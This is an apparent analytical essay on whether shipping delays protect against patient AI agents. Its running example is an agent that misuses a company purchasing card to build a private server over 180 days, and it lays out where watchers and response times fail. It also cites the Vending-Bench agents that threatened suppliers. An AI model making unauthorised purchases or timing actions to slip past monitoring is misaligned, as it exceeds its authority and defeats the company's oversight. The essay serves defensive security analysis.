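# Why shipping delays of a few days do not deter a patient planner

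## What the argument says

The argument is that a shipping delay of a few days gives very little protection against a patient planner, meaning a person or AI system whose plan loses little value when it takes longer. An AI agent (a program that carries out tasks for someone with little supervision) can place an order online in seconds but must then wait days for the parcel. The argument opposes a view sometimes held by people who discuss the risks of AI, who count such waits as a protection, reasoning that software moves fast while parcels, factories and laboratories do not.

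An example with harmless goods makes the argument easier to test. A company gives an AI agent a purchasing card for office supplies. Without permission, the agent uses the card to buy parts for a private server. The server needs 40 ordinary parts, such as fans, cables, memory, drives, a case and a power supply. The agent places the first order on day 0 and the last on day 175, roughly one every four and a half days. Each parcel takes five days to arrive, so the last part arrives on day 180.

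The agent does not wait for one parcel to arrive before ordering the next, so most of the shipping time does not delay the plan. The plan takes 180 days and includes forty deliveries of five days each, or 200 days of shipping in total. If every parcel arrived the instant the agent paid for it, the plan would finish on day 175. Shipping therefore adds only five days, a little under 3 percent of the plan's length.

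### One order, from checkout to delivery

In the fourteenth order, for example, the agent buys a cooling fan. At checkout on day 58, it selects the fan, enters the company's address and confirms. The shop sends the card details through a card network to the bank that issued the card, and the bank approves or declines the payment within seconds. Warehouse staff then pack the fan and hand it to a carrier, usually within a day or so. The parcel spends most of the remaining time moving between depots and, if it crosses a border, through customs. Someone at the company's front desk receives it on day 63.

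Each stage has a potential watcher, a party that could notice the purchase and act on it: the seller, the bank, the carrier, a customs office, or the agent's operator (here, the company). These parties differ greatly in how closely they look and how fast they act. But the bank approves or declines the payment in the first few seconds, and most of the five days after that is handling. While the fan is in a delivery van, nobody is responsible for reviewing the purchase.

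In 2026 an agent can do the ordering with commercial tools. According to Infostart's *Ismét ügynökök figyelik minden lépésünket* (2026), Amazon's Alexa for Shopping buys a product automatically once the price reaches a level the customer has set, whereas OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet waits for the customer's approval and Google's Universal Cart only watches prices and stock. The closest thing to the company card in the example is a Mastercard product of June 2026, which lets a business issue credentials to its own agents, define what they may buy and how much they may spend, and record every transaction, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments*. In an interview for Roberts's *AI agents are shopping like never before* (2026), Mastercard's head of product called the autumn of 2026 "a bit of a turning point". The change is far from complete. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI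 Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* reports that JPMorgan Chase blocks agents that try to pay with a card number its customer has given them, though cards from some other large banks go through. Only 6 percent of consumers would let an agent buy something on its own, according to PYMNTS's *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can’t Connect Visits to Sales*.

Agents have already made commitments that their users did not want. Infostart reports second-hand that Muse, Meta's personal agent, booked a non-refundable holiday let for a Meta employee without permission. CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* describes a start-up founder whose agent secured him a speaking slot at Davos for a $30,000 fee he could not afford. Both cases were single transactions, so neither demonstrates the persistence that the server example assumes, where an agent works through a shopping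 list over half a year.

### The premises

The argument runs as follows.

1. Waiting costs this planner little.
2. Delay stops nothing by itself.
3. Delay helps only if a watcher notices the purchase and acts in time.
4. No watcher is likely to notice items that look ordinary one by one.
5. So a shipping delay of days does not deter the planner.

In the conclusion, to "deter" a planner means to cause it not to try because of what it expects to happen. This differs from interrupting a plan, which means stopping it before it succeeds. If a clerk at the front desk opens the box, asks who ordered a fan and has the card cancelled, the clerk has interrupted the agent's plan. The clerk would have deterred the agent only if the agent had foreseen this and never placed the first order.

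The argument has a gap. Premises 3 and 4 are about what watchers actually do, but the conclusion is about what the planner expects them to do. An agent that overestimates the clerk's vigilance might give up on the server even though nobody would ever have looked. So the argument must also assume that the planner's expectations roughly match the facts. That seems reasonable when designing a safeguard, since few companies would want to depend on an agent being wrong about them.

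The premises also differ a good deal in how secure they are, and in what sort of evidence could overturn them.

Premise 1, that waiting loses the planner little, is plausible for the server because a server is worth about as much in July as in January. Whether it holds more widely depends on deadlines and on discounting, which is how much less a later result is worth than an earlier one. If the company intends to retire the agent on day 120, a 180-day plan is no use to the agent, however patient it is.

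Premise 2 is close to a truth of logic, since a parcel that arrives late has still arrived. The natural way to check it is to look at historical cases of slow acquisition and see whether delay alone ended the attempt or someone had to intervene.

Premise 3 introduces two quantities: the chance per day that a watcher recognises the plan as suspect, and the time from that moment to an action that stops it. A five-day delay is ample if the seller has doubts on the first day and cancels on the second, but it does not help if the first person to look is an auditor in the eighth month. The evidence for this premise is partly arithmetic and partly the record of how quickly banks, sellers and operators act in practice, including in the AI incidents of 2026.

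Premise 4 is the most vulnerable part of the argument. A fan or a power supply looks ordinary on its own, but 40 server parts bought on one card and sent to one address may not. Whether anyone would see them together depends on whether someone combines purchase records from several orders, sellers or accounts. If companies do this routinely and well, premise 4 fails for the server, and the conclusion loses its support no matter how patient the agent is.

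### A dispute that began with chips

The disagreement predates shopping agents. In June 1999, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became one of the best-known writers on AI risk, was discussing on an internet mailing list how a self-improving AI might get faster and faster. Doug Jones of the Rotary Rocket Company raised a "question/quibble/objection". In *Re: Singularity in 18 months?*, Jones (1999) granted that an AI could rewrite its own software as quickly as it liked, but argued that it would also need faster hardware, and that even a prototype run of chips takes several weeks to make. He concluded that such an AI would probably double its speed no more than once a month. That was still about 18 times faster than Moore's law, the historical trend in chip performance, which he took to be a doubling every 18 months. He thought the wait would give people more time to prepare and adjust.

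Yudkowsky (1999), replying under the same subject line, pointed to services that make physical products to order from emailed designs. He said the whole process took "about a week", or less if the customer paid for overnight courier. Jones (1999), in *Hardware fab latency*, replied that nobody was close to making processors this way. Even if someone managed it, he argued, the new designs would need extensive testing, and researchers would then have to interpret the results. Without a quick way to make hardware, progress would still be "bottlenecked by hardware".

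Yudkowsky and Jones were partly discussing different things. Yudkowsky's week is the turnaround on an order, whereas Jones's month is the time for a full round of improvement, which includes the order as one step. A faster courier shortens the week a lot but may hardly change the month.

Yudkowsky (2008) returned to this point in a chapter on AI for the Oxford University Press volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He cited suppliers who offered a 72-hour turnaround, and imagined an AI going from its first insight to physical equipment that worked at its own speed in about a week. He acknowledged that this was only a scenario he had thought of. He also calculated that a mind running a million times faster than a human one would do a year of thinking every 31 seconds. A week of waiting for parcels would therefore give it about 19,500 years to think, and it could spend much of that time looking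 for a quicker route.

Yudkowsky's imagined AI wants to act quickly, and he cites the short turnaround to show that it could. The patient agent with the server does not need a 72-hour supplier. Its plan would be much the same if parcels took three weeks. The last order would still go out on day 175, and the plan would end on day 196. Someone making the patience argument can therefore accept nearly everything Jones said about speed.

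In *What Core Argument?*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky in those years, quoted Yudkowsky's remark that a week is really 10<sup>49</sup> Planck intervals (a Planck interval is the smallest unit of time that means anything in physics). Hanson answered that such big numbers are no evidence of how easy it is to find large improvements quickly. He guessed that an AI would have to double its capability about 60 times to go from unimportant to unstoppable within a week, or once in just under three hours. At Jones's pace of one doubling a month, 60 doublings would take five years, though the comparison is rough because Jones meant doublings of speed and Hanson meant something broader. Five years would give others far more time to respond than one week would, but a planner that can wait that long reaches the same capability.

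### Thinking instead of testing

The fullest recent statement on Yudkowsky's side is *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It opens with the concession that minds that think a thousand times faster than humans would not necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster, because they would still have to wait for results. Its example is a three-hour grocery trip that includes two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the shopping still takes an hour, so the whole trip is only two and a half times as fast.

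The page replies that thinking can replace some of the waiting. Sometimes old data already contain the answer. Einstein's general relativity was not tested on new data until the eclipse of 1919, but it already accounted for an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory got wrong, and careful physicists could have accepted it on that basis. Sometimes a planner can run many tests at once, or build something that works whichever guess turns out to be right. Engineers cannot keep launching new space probes, so they put enormous effort into getting a single probe right and pack it with instruments that they can redirect from Earth. The page concludes that the need for experiments may well limit how fast an AI can act, but that this limit is "a lot weaker" than it looks.

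In the server example, building for every outcome would mean buying both candidate power supplies instead of ordering one, testing it and perhaps ordering the other. Buying both costs a little more money and saves five days.

The page's examples are hand-picked, so it is hard to tell from them how widely this holds. Einstein was right, but plenty of elegant theories have fitted the old data and then failed. The Human Genome Project, another example on the page, is mixed evidence. Its scientists kept working on their bottlenecks and mapped most of the genome in the last two years with better methods. They finished two years ahead of a fifteen-year schedule, but the project still took thirteen years.

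Critics think the waiting is much harder to avoid. Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that enough intelligence can solve problems by thought alone. In an essay on his site The Technium, he argues that a physicist a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without building a collider. A simulation can run fast, but somebody has to check it against the thing it simulates, in real time. He also writes that experiments on living things "take years, or months, or at least days". An intelligence also needs prototypes, including some that fail.

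Neither side has many numbers to support its view. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that researchers have thought hard about how capable AI might become but hardly at all about how long a given technology would take to build with AI of a given capability. Epoch AI's staff could think of only one public attempt to work this out, Damon Binder's analysis of solar power that robots could build, in which the system doubled in size in a matter of weeks. So anyone who is confident that physical work needs hundreds of slow rounds, or that it needs three, is relying mostly on intuition.

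### Slowing a plan and stopping it

If the critics are right that physical work takes many rounds of trial, shipping could delay a plan much more. For example, if each of the server's 40 parts could be ordered only after the previous one had been tested, the orders could no longer overlap. With five days of shipping and two days of testing for each part, the plan would take 40 × 7 = 280 days, compared with 80 days if delivery were instant. Shipping would therefore add 200 days, rather than the five it added in the original schedule.

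Kelly and Jones are right that it matters a great deal how many steps must wait for the result of an earlier step. For the server the number is small, because the parts are standard and manufacturers publish what fits with what. Mistakes would add slightly to that number. In shopping tests that Infostart attributes to Visa, even the best AI models failed almost a fifth of the time. At that rate the agent would get about eight of its 40 parts wrong, but most of the replacements would be in transit while it was still ordering other things, so the finish might slip by a week or two. The server is a favourable case for the argument, which would be weaker for a plan that required more discovery, such as building a device that nobody had built before.

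But a plan that takes 280 days still finishes. Delay stops a plan only if something else happens in the extra time. The plan might run into a deadline. At 400 dependent rounds, the same arithmetic gives more than seven and a half years, by which time the company will probably have replaced the agent and the card will have expired. Or a person might notice and act. Jones's original message fits the second possibility rather well, since he saw slow hardware as beneficial because of what people could do in the meantime.

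Trial and error also makes it more likely that someone will notice the purchases. An agent that has to experiment sends parts back, orders near-duplicates and writes to suppliers with questions. Each of these brings the purchase to a person's attention again, and a third return of the same power supply is more likely to make someone at the shop or in the accounts department curious than a single order for a fan.

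## Whether the planner can afford to wait

Premise 1, that waiting loses the planner little, requires the planner to be both willing and able to wait. It must still want the server almost as much after the delay. It must also keep track of its plan, and even a willing planner may forget which parts it has ordered or conclude on the fourth day that a parcel still in transit has been stolen. The evidence on willingness comes mostly from questionnaires about money and the evidence on ability from simulated businesses, and the two support slightly different conclusions.

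### What five days cost

Economists and psychologists express willingness to wait as a discount rate, or how fast a reward loses value with delay. If the rate stays the same however long the wait, the discounting is exponential. A reward of size A that arrives in D days is then worth A × e<sup>−rD</sup> today, where r is the daily rate, and each day of waiting removes the same fraction of whatever value remains. If the rate falls as the wait gets longer, the discounting is hyperbolic. The usual formula is

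V = A / (1 + kD)

where V is the value today and k is the daily rate at the start. By day D the rate has dropped to k / (1 + kD), so the first day of a wait costs more than the hundredth.

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) uses the hyperbolic formula to compare language models with people. Its human figures come from an older study, in which heroin patients had a k of about 0.025 per day and a control group about 0.013. Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini both had a k of 0.0016.

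For a single order that takes five days, the control group's rate gives 1 / (1 + 0.013 × 5), or 0.94, so the wait reduces the order's value by about 6 percent. At a rate of 0.0016, the reduction is 0.8 percent. If the server were worth $3,000 to the planner on arrival, the wait would reduce its value by about $183 at the first rate and $24 at the second. A loss of that size would deter only a planner for whom the plan was barely worthwhile even without the delay.

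In the server plan the five days come at the end of 175 others, when a hyperbolic discounter hardly notices them.

| | k per day | Five days on one order | Five more days after 175 | All 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and Gemini | 0.0016 | 0.8% | 0.6% | 22% |
| Human control group | 0.013 | 6.1% | 1.9% | 70% |
| Heroin patients | 0.025 | 11% | 2.3% | 82% |

The last column matters most. A planner with ordinary human impatience would find the server plan unattractive because ordering takes half a year. It could avoid most of that delay by ordering everything in the first week, but no change to the schedule would remove the shipping time.

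Exponential discounting would make the five days matter more. At a constant rate of 1.3 percent a day, they reduce value by 6.3 percent whenever they occur, and the full 180 days reduce it by 90 percent. For one parcel, the choice of formula makes almost no difference.

Waiting can also benefit the planner. *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) reduces such decisions to one rule, which is to wait while the reward grows faster than the discount rate and collect it when the two are equal. A planner with a k of 0.0016 therefore gains by waiting five days for anything that improves the server by more than 0.8 percent, such as a slightly larger drive at the same price. Someone with the human rate would want an improvement of at least 6.5 percent.

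### How patient language models are

The figure of 0.0016 comes from a 27-item questionnaire that Kirby and colleagues had used to compare the heroin patients with the controls. One question offers $31 today or $85 in seven days. Someone indifferent between the two has a k of (85/31 − 1) / 7, or about 0.25, so a person who takes the $31 discounts more steeply than that. A person's score is the k that fits the most of their 27 answers.

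Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave the questions to Claude, Gemini and two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. They asked the Qwen models to answer first as a 35-year-old with a stable job and then as a heroin patient. Qwen3-4B's discount rate was 0.0025 in the first role and 0.0041 in the second, and Qwen3-8B's rose from 0.0016 to 0.0025. The researchers describe these rates as three to eight times lower than those of the human controls. The factor of three comes from Qwen3-4B as the heroin patient, and without that role the range is five to eight.

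The models' patience did not hold up in a closer test, which fixed the immediate sum and the delay for each question and varied the later sum until the model changed its answer. Qwen3-4B had a median k of 0.018, meaning it discounted somewhat more steeply than the human controls. Qwen3-8B switched on only eight of the 27 questions, and its median k on those was 0.057. When asked to reason before answering, Qwen3-4B took $31 today over $620 in a week. Qwen3-8B, in the role of the heroin patient, chose to wait 117 days for the same $54 it could have had at once. In another case, Qwen3-4B chose $47 today over $924 in 160 days but switched when the later sum was $925, and gave nearly identical reasons both times.

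This search covered only the two Qwen models, which are very small by 2026 standards, so it leaves open whether Claude's 0.0016 would hold up. A second experiment included stronger models. Each of its 30 models made 960 choices between $20,000 in six months and either $100,000, $300,000 or $500,000 in ten years. When the prompt set no deadline, Claude Opus 4.7 chose the later sum 94 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 88 percent. Even when the later sum was only $100,000, they chose it 81 and 63 percent of the time.

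A typical person would probably have done the opposite at $100,000, because with a k of 0.013, $20,000 in six months is worth about $5,900 today and $100,000 in ten years about $2,100. These estimates stretch the formula a long way, since the questionnaire asks about waits of days and months. But not every strong model had a clear preference about time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the later sum 94 percent of the time when it was listed second and 17 percent when it was listed first.

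Other prompts in the same experiment required the money to arrive within one, two or five years. Only the six-month option met these deadlines, so even a patient planner should choose it. The Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Mini did so at least 95 percent of the time, while most of the small open models chose it less than half the time. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the model studied most closely, mostly took whichever option was listed first, so it picked money that would arrive too late about half the time.

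The paper suggests that Claude may have passed by using a crude rule, "under ten years, take the short option", without working out what could arrive in time. This criticism seems a little unfair, because the later sum arrives in exactly ten years, so a ten-year cutoff also gives the right answer. The better evidence is that the smaller Claude models went back to choosing by list position when the deadline was 20 or 50 years away.

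In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had already reached a similar conclusion about patience by a different method. They offered models $1,000 now or another amount, from half to thirty times as much, after a delay of one to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the amount at which a model had no preference between waiting and taking the $1,000, and they drew a discount curve through these points. A hyperbola fitted GPT-4o's curve closely and an exponential fitted it badly. The hyperbolic fit improved with model size. They took this to mean that larger models place considerable weight on the distant future.

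A hyperbolic curve describes how the discount rate changes over a wait, so it does not by itself show that a planner is patient. Someone who takes $31 today over $85 next week can have a hyperbolic curve too. In their main analysis, Mazeika and colleagues also left out the models whose answers formed no consistent curve, so their sample over-represents models that answer consistently.

### What a questionnaire shows about conduct

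It is unclear how much these answers reflect behaviour, since the models received no money and did not have to wait. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) reproduces a chatbot's explanation of its answers to similar questions about whether to take 20 cents in four weeks or a little less sooner. The chatbot wrote that it had no sense of time and no use for money, and that it had estimated a discount rate often seen in people.

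A chatbot's account of how it works is weak evidence. If Claude and Gemini were estimating in the same way, their answers would probably also be near 0.013, but they look more like personal finance advice. Either way, the number may reflect the text a model learned from more than what the model would do when making purchases for a company.

Human questionnaires have a milder version of this problem. Tannira and Bettencourt note that discount rates measured in the laboratory only weakly predict behaviour outside it. With models, the wording of the prompt adds more noise. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) found that models that reason before answering come closer to maximising expected value than models that do not, but a prompt that induced mild fear made them refuse every gamble. A discount rate measured with a neutral prompt might shift as easily in the middle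 of a real task.

Even the erratic answers give little reason to rely on shipping delays as a deterrent. A five-day delay reduces the value by about 8 percent at Qwen3-4B's median of 0.018, and by about 22 percent at Qwen3-8B's 0.057. A worthwhile plan would still be worth carrying out after either reduction. An agent also does not need to care about the future in order to wait. It may carry out each item on a list when it falls due, without weighing the delay at all.

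### Buyers who cool off

Delay does deter some buyers. The best-studied case is American state laws that make people wait several days between buying a handgun and collecting it. *Handgun waiting periods reduce gun deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) used every change in these laws since 1970 and estimated that waiting periods cut gun homicides by about 17 percent. As a further check, it examined the Brady Act, a federal law that temporarily imposed a five-day wait in 1994 on states that had none.

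Later studies support the direction of the effect more than its size. Edwards, Nesson and colleagues (2018), in *Looking Down the Barrel of a Loaded Gun*, found that purchase delays between 1990 and 2013 were associated with 2 to 5 percent fewer gun suicides, with no significant rise in suicides by other means and no significant change in homicides. Koenig and Schindler (2023), in *Impulse Purchases, Gun Ownership, and Homicides*, studied the surge in American gun demand that began in late 2012. Handgun sales rose less in states with purchase delays, and homicide rates there were about 2 percent lower than in other states over the same months, mainly because there were fewer impulsive assaults.

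Ordinary discounting does not explain these results very well. A five-day delay reduces the value of a reward by only 11 percent, even at the heroin patients' rate. More likely, the delay works because the buyer's anger or despair passes during the wait, and he no longer wants what he wanted on the first day.

The server agent's goal is stored in its instructions and notes, so a five-day wait doesn't weaken it. The handgun law also makes the buyer return to the shop and decide again at a calmer moment, whereas a parcel arrives without a second decision. Suppose an agent misreads an email and orders 40 fans, a mistake it would never repeat. This is about as impulsive as an agent can be, and by the next day it may have no trace of the idea, but the fans still arrive on day five unless somebody cancels the order.

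### Keeping hold of the plan

The early evidence on ability was much less favourable to the patience argument. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) put language models in charge of a simulated vending machine. The agent started with $500, paid $2 a day in fees, and ordered stock by email from wholesalers, who delivered it a few days later. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ended with an average of $2,218, against $844 for the one human who tried the task. But every model had some runs that failed, usually because of a problem with a delivery.

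When the agent placed an order, it received an email with an expected arrival date. On the morning of that date, it assumed that the goods had arrived and told a helper program to put them in the machine. The goods could arrive later in the day, so the helper reported an error. The agent then treated a wait of a few hours as a crisis. One run of Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed and, when the $2 fee kept coming out of its account, tried to report a cybercrime to the FBI. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money and threatened legal action, first with 30 days' notice and eventually with one second's notice. Backlund and Petersson point out that the agents could have recovered by waiting for the delivery email or checking the stock again later.

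A full memory did not explain the failures. The day a model's memory filled up had almost no correlation (0.17) with the day its sales stopped, and GPT-4o mini did worse with more memory. Setting the daily fee to zero made waiting free, but GPT-4o mini still sold no more than before and tended to get stuck in loops, skipping from one day to the next without doing anything.

Those results come from models of early 2025. Andon Labs, the company behind the benchmark, has since released Vending-Bench 2, which runs for a simulated year. In *AutoVend*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) tested far more recent models on a bigger business, with 20 machines at factories, campuses, offices and housing blocks, one warehouse, and 1,372 products to choose from. The simulation lasts 180 days, the same length as the server plan, and orders reach the warehouse about three days after the agent places them. The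 agent begins with 40,000 yuan, and its score is its cash plus the cost of its unexpired stock on the last day.

A simple program that follows fixed inventory rules ended with about 211,000 yuan, more than four of the five models. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 309,000, while GLM-5.3-Flash reached 148,000, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 134,000, Claude Sonnet 5.5 103,000 and Kimi K3 92,000. Each model had three runs in one simulated world, so the ranking in the middle may not mean much, but all three of GPT-6.1 Sol's runs beat the program and none of the other 12 did.

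The agents did poorly at running a chain of vending machines, but they were better at carrying a plan through a wait. All 15 runs ended with more money than they started with. On day 170 of one run, Kimi K3 tried to restock seven sites while an order was still in transit, and the system rejected all 49 of its requests. Kimi K3 ended the day and waited for the delivery, whereas a similar situation had led Claude 3.5 Sonnet to contact the FBI.

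Other failures involve memory more directly. On day 163, GLM-5.3-Flash tried to allocate more units of a product than the warehouse held, then corrected the error. By day 168 it had lost the solution and made the same four impossible requests again. In 13 of the 15 runs, the business also grew more slowly late in the simulation than early on, although Shi and colleagues caution that conditions in the simulated market had changed too.

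The server is a much easier job than AutoVend because the agent knows how many fans it needs, and a power supply does not go out of date in 30 days. The plan needs only a list of 40 parts and a record of which have arrived. The rule-based program is the most instructive participant here, because it kept ordering sensibly for six months with almost no intelligence. If the agent can write down its plan in the first week, it can rely on a calendar for much of the waiting that remains.

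### How an agent waits without doing anything

A language model computes only when a program calls it. To wait for a fan to arrive, the agent can write a note with the order number, expected date and next step, and schedule a new session for that date. The session then ends, and the scheduler calls the model again five days later. The model reads the note, checks the inbox, and either marks the fan as delivered or sets another date. An email from the carrier could start the session instead, which would avoid the mistake made by Vending-Bench's agents, which assumed that an order had arrived because its expected date had come.

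Both benchmarks contain parts of this arrangement. Backlund and Petersson gave their agents a scratchpad, two kinds of database and a command that skips to the next morning. AutoVend's agent has a notebook that stays intact when the software condenses the conversation to save space.

Waiting uses few tokens (words or parts of words). If the server agent wakes once a day for 180 days and reads 2,000 tokens of notes each time, it reads 360,000 tokens in total, while a typical run of Vending-Bench used around 25 million. The wait also has no length for the model, because it does not think between calls. Yudkowsky's fast mind, by contrast, could spend a week's wait thinking.

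The note is the weak point. If it lists the order but not why the agent chose that fan, the next session may buy one that does not fit. If the agent never writes down what went wrong, it may do what GLM-5.3-Flash did on day 168.

### When five days are expensive

An AI planner may have reasons to hurry that a questionnaire about money does not measure. Tannira and Bettencourt regard the chance of losing a reward during the wait as the most important source of discounting. The risk of death explains little of the discounting measured in people, because it predicts rates ten to a hundred times smaller. But a software agent can face a much higher risk of losing the reward than a person does. If something ends the plan with a fixed chance each day, and the planner expects to last a year on average, waiting five days reduces the plan's value by 1.4 percent. If it expects to last a month, the same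 wait reduces the value by 15 percent.

Model retirement tends to be less of a problem than this suggests, because a company can announce the date in advance. If the company plans to retire the agent on day 200, the server is finished on day 180, with 20 days to spare. If the date is day 178, the agent would succeed with instant delivery and fail with a five-day wait, but it could still succeed by placing its last order on day 170 instead of day 175. The delay changes the outcome only when the plan has too little slack to absorb it and the planner cannot start sooner.

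Retiring the model may not end the plan, either. The company may put a newer model into the same system, with the same card, calendar and notebook. The new model might carry on with the fans because they look like somebody's unfinished work, or it might read the notes and ask who wanted a server. A planner that expected its successor to ask would have reason to finish before the change.

An agent whose session ends after a few hours, and which has no saved notes or scheduler, cannot carry out a plan that requires it to act after a delivery five days later. In this case a short shipping delay comes closest to the protection people hope for, but a company gives up that protection when it adds memory and timers to make the agent more useful. Even without those additions, the delay does not stop a plan that needs nothing more from the agent after checkout, because the parcel will still arrive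 after the session has ended.

Waiting costs money when the planner has running costs or needs the goods to earn income. A five-day delay costs $10 in daily fees in Vending-Bench, or 2 percent of the starting balance, and 400 yuan in rent on 20 machines in AutoVend, or 1 percent. Lost growth costs more. Suppose a small trader earns 10 percent on its stock in each ten-day cycle and reinvests everything. Over 180 days it completes 18 cycles and multiplies its money by about 5.6. If each cycle takes five days longer, it completes 12 and multiplies its money by 3.1. The server agent doesn't have this problem because it spends the company's money at checkout and needs no income from the parts.

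Rival systems matter when only the first to finish gets the prize. The server agent has no rival for the company's fans, but a planner that does have one risks losing if it waits five days and the rival finishes in that time. If the rival is equally likely to finish on any of the next 100 days, the chance of this is 5 percent. If both are due to finish this week, it may be close to 100 percent. A shipping delay that also holds up the rival largely cancels out.

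Even a planner in a hurry may respond to a deadline by working faster instead of giving up. The server agent could order all 40 parts on day 0 and have them by day 5, with all 40 boxes reaching the front desk on the same morning.

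## When a delay gives protection

According to premises 2 and 3, a delay stops nothing by itself and helps only if someone notices the purchase and acts in time. Engineers who protect buildings arrived at much the same rule for walls and locks decades ago, and their methods for calculating with it apply fairly well to parcels.

A smaller version of the server example makes the rule easier to apply. Suppose the company already has 39 of the 40 parts in a cupboard, and the agent needs only a fan. It orders the fan on day 0, the parcel arrives on day 5, and the server is then complete. (In the original plan watchers have months to notice something, which changes the numbers a good deal.)

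### Delay before and after detection

Purvis (2013), in *Here's How Real Security Systems Should Be Designed*, interviewed Mary Lynn Garcia, who wrote a well-known textbook on physical security. One of her design principles is that "delay without detection is not effective". The minutes a wall adds to a burglar's work matter only if somebody is on the way. If the police need 20 minutes to reach a shop, she told Purvis, its barriers must hold for longer than that. *Access Delay*, a chapter of her textbook, explains that few sites can afford a guard at every door, so barriers have to hold the intruder until guards arrive.

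In 2015 a gang drilled through a 20-inch concrete wall in Hatton Garden, London, and took £14 million in diamonds from a safe deposit company. Ross Anderson cites the burglary in *Locks and Alarms*, a chapter of his 2020 textbook on security engineering, to show that even concrete fails against thieves who can work undisturbed all weekend.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's 2021 *Handbook on the Design of Physical Protection Systems*, written for nuclear sites, is more exact about timing. A barrier may slow an intruder before anyone knows he is there, but only the delay after the first detection helps the response. Detection requires a sensor or a person to notice something, and then someone to check that it is a real threat. If an automatic warning about the fan order sits unread until day 4, the company has detected the order on day 4 at the earliest.

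Sandia National Laboratories' *Basics of Physical Protection Systems* (2010), a set of training slides, draws this as two lines. The upper line runs from the start of the intruder's task to its end. The lower line starts at the first alarm, continues while someone checks it, and ends when the guards reach the intruder. The system works if the lower line ends first. It fails if the intruder's task is too short, the alarm comes too late, or the guards are too slow. For the fan, these failures would be same-day delivery, a clerk who wonders about the fan only when the box is on the desk, and a suspicious seller who waits a week for the company to answer an email.

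The slides also recommend putting detection at the edge of a site and delay close to what needs protecting, so that most of the delay comes after the alarm. An online order already has this layout, with the payment check at the start and five days of handling after it. But the bank mainly checks whether the card is good and has little way of knowing whether the company wants a fan. If a payment check could reliably detect an unauthorised fan order, the five days that follow would be excellent protection.

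### The last useful moment

The last useful moment is the latest time at which detection still leaves enough time to respond. It equals the time at which the plan succeeds minus the response time. If the company needs two days to trace the order, reach the seller and have the parcel sent back, the last useful moment for the fan is day 3. A clerk who queries the card statement on day 4 is too late, even though the parcel is still in transit. If the company needs six days to respond, the last useful moment falls a day before the agent places the order, so detecting the order at any point during shipping would be too late.

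The IAEA's name for the last check that comes early enough is the critical detection point. Its handbook calculates the chance of interruption from the checks up to and including that point:

P = 1 − (1 − p<sub>1</sub>)(1 − p<sub>2</sub>) … (1 − p<sub>K</sub>)

Here p<sub>1</sub> is the chance that the first check detects the intruder, p<sub>2</sub> is the chance for the second, and so on up to K, the number of checks that happen early enough for a response. Later checks do not appear in the formula, however good they are. Suppose the bank has a 1 percent chance of recognising the fan order as suspect, the warehouse 2 percent, the carrier's first depot 1 percent and the front desk 30 percent. If a response takes two days, the check at the front desk comes too late, and the chance of interruption is 1 − 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.99, or about 4 percent. If that check happened early enough, the chance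 would be 33 percent.

The IAEA counts an intruder as interrupted when enough guards arrive in time. The guards may still lose the fight, so the handbook multiplies the chance of interruption by the chance that they then win. Similarly, a company may reach a seller in time to stop a parcel, only to find that the seller won't recall it. In the patience argument, "interruption" includes both responding in time and succeeding.

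Winn Schwartau, a writer on computer security, applied this thinking to networks. He calls it Time Based Security, and his condition for a secure system is

protection time > detection time + reaction time

In his main example, thieves smash a jeweller's window, which gives no protection time. The alarm detects them within a second. He allows two minutes for the alarm to dial the police, for the police to check the call and pass it on, and for a car to arrive. The thieves therefore have 121 seconds in the shop, which he calls the exposure time.

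Schwartau assumes zero protection time for networks because nobody can say how long a firewall will hold, whereas a firm can measure how fast it detects and reacts to an attack. For a parcel, the checkout page gives an estimate of the protection time, such as five days, but probably few companies have ever measured how long they take to notice an odd purchase and cancel it.

He considers reaction the most neglected part of security and divides it into notifying someone, getting that person to where they can act, and fixing the problem. He normally allows two minutes for notification but mentions cases as long as 64 hours, from five o'clock on a Friday to nine on a Monday. That would take up more than half of the fan's 120 hours.

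### The hijacking of flight ET-702

On 17 February 2014, the co-pilot of Ethiopian Airlines flight ET-702, from Addis Ababa to Rome, waited until the captain went to the toilet, then locked the cockpit door. He told air traffic control that he had hijacked the plane, and he headed for Geneva to ask for asylum. AIN's *Swiss Fighters Stay On Ground During Hijack* (2014) places the start of the hijacking over Sudan, but DW's *Co-pilot behind hijacking* (2014) quotes the head of Geneva airport as placing it over Italy. Either way, Swiss officials knew about it by 4:30 a.m., according to the news site The Local, and the plane landed at 6:02.

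No Swiss fighter met the plane. The air force worked only office hours, which TheJournal.ie (2014) gave as 8 a.m. to noon and 1:30 to 5 p.m., and its bases closed at weekends. Swiss officials had 92 minutes' warning, but the bases would not open for three and a half hours. The air force told AIN that it could have flown with more warning, so in its own view the alert came too late. 17 February was a Monday, so the bases had last been open on Friday afternoon, more than two days before the plane took off.

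In *When to Invest in Security?*, Farhang and Grossklags (2017) use the flight to introduce a mathematical version of Schwartau's model, which they date to 1999. They count the whole hijacking, from the locked door to the landing, as protection time. The detection time was very short because the hijacker announced himself, but the reaction time was excessive.

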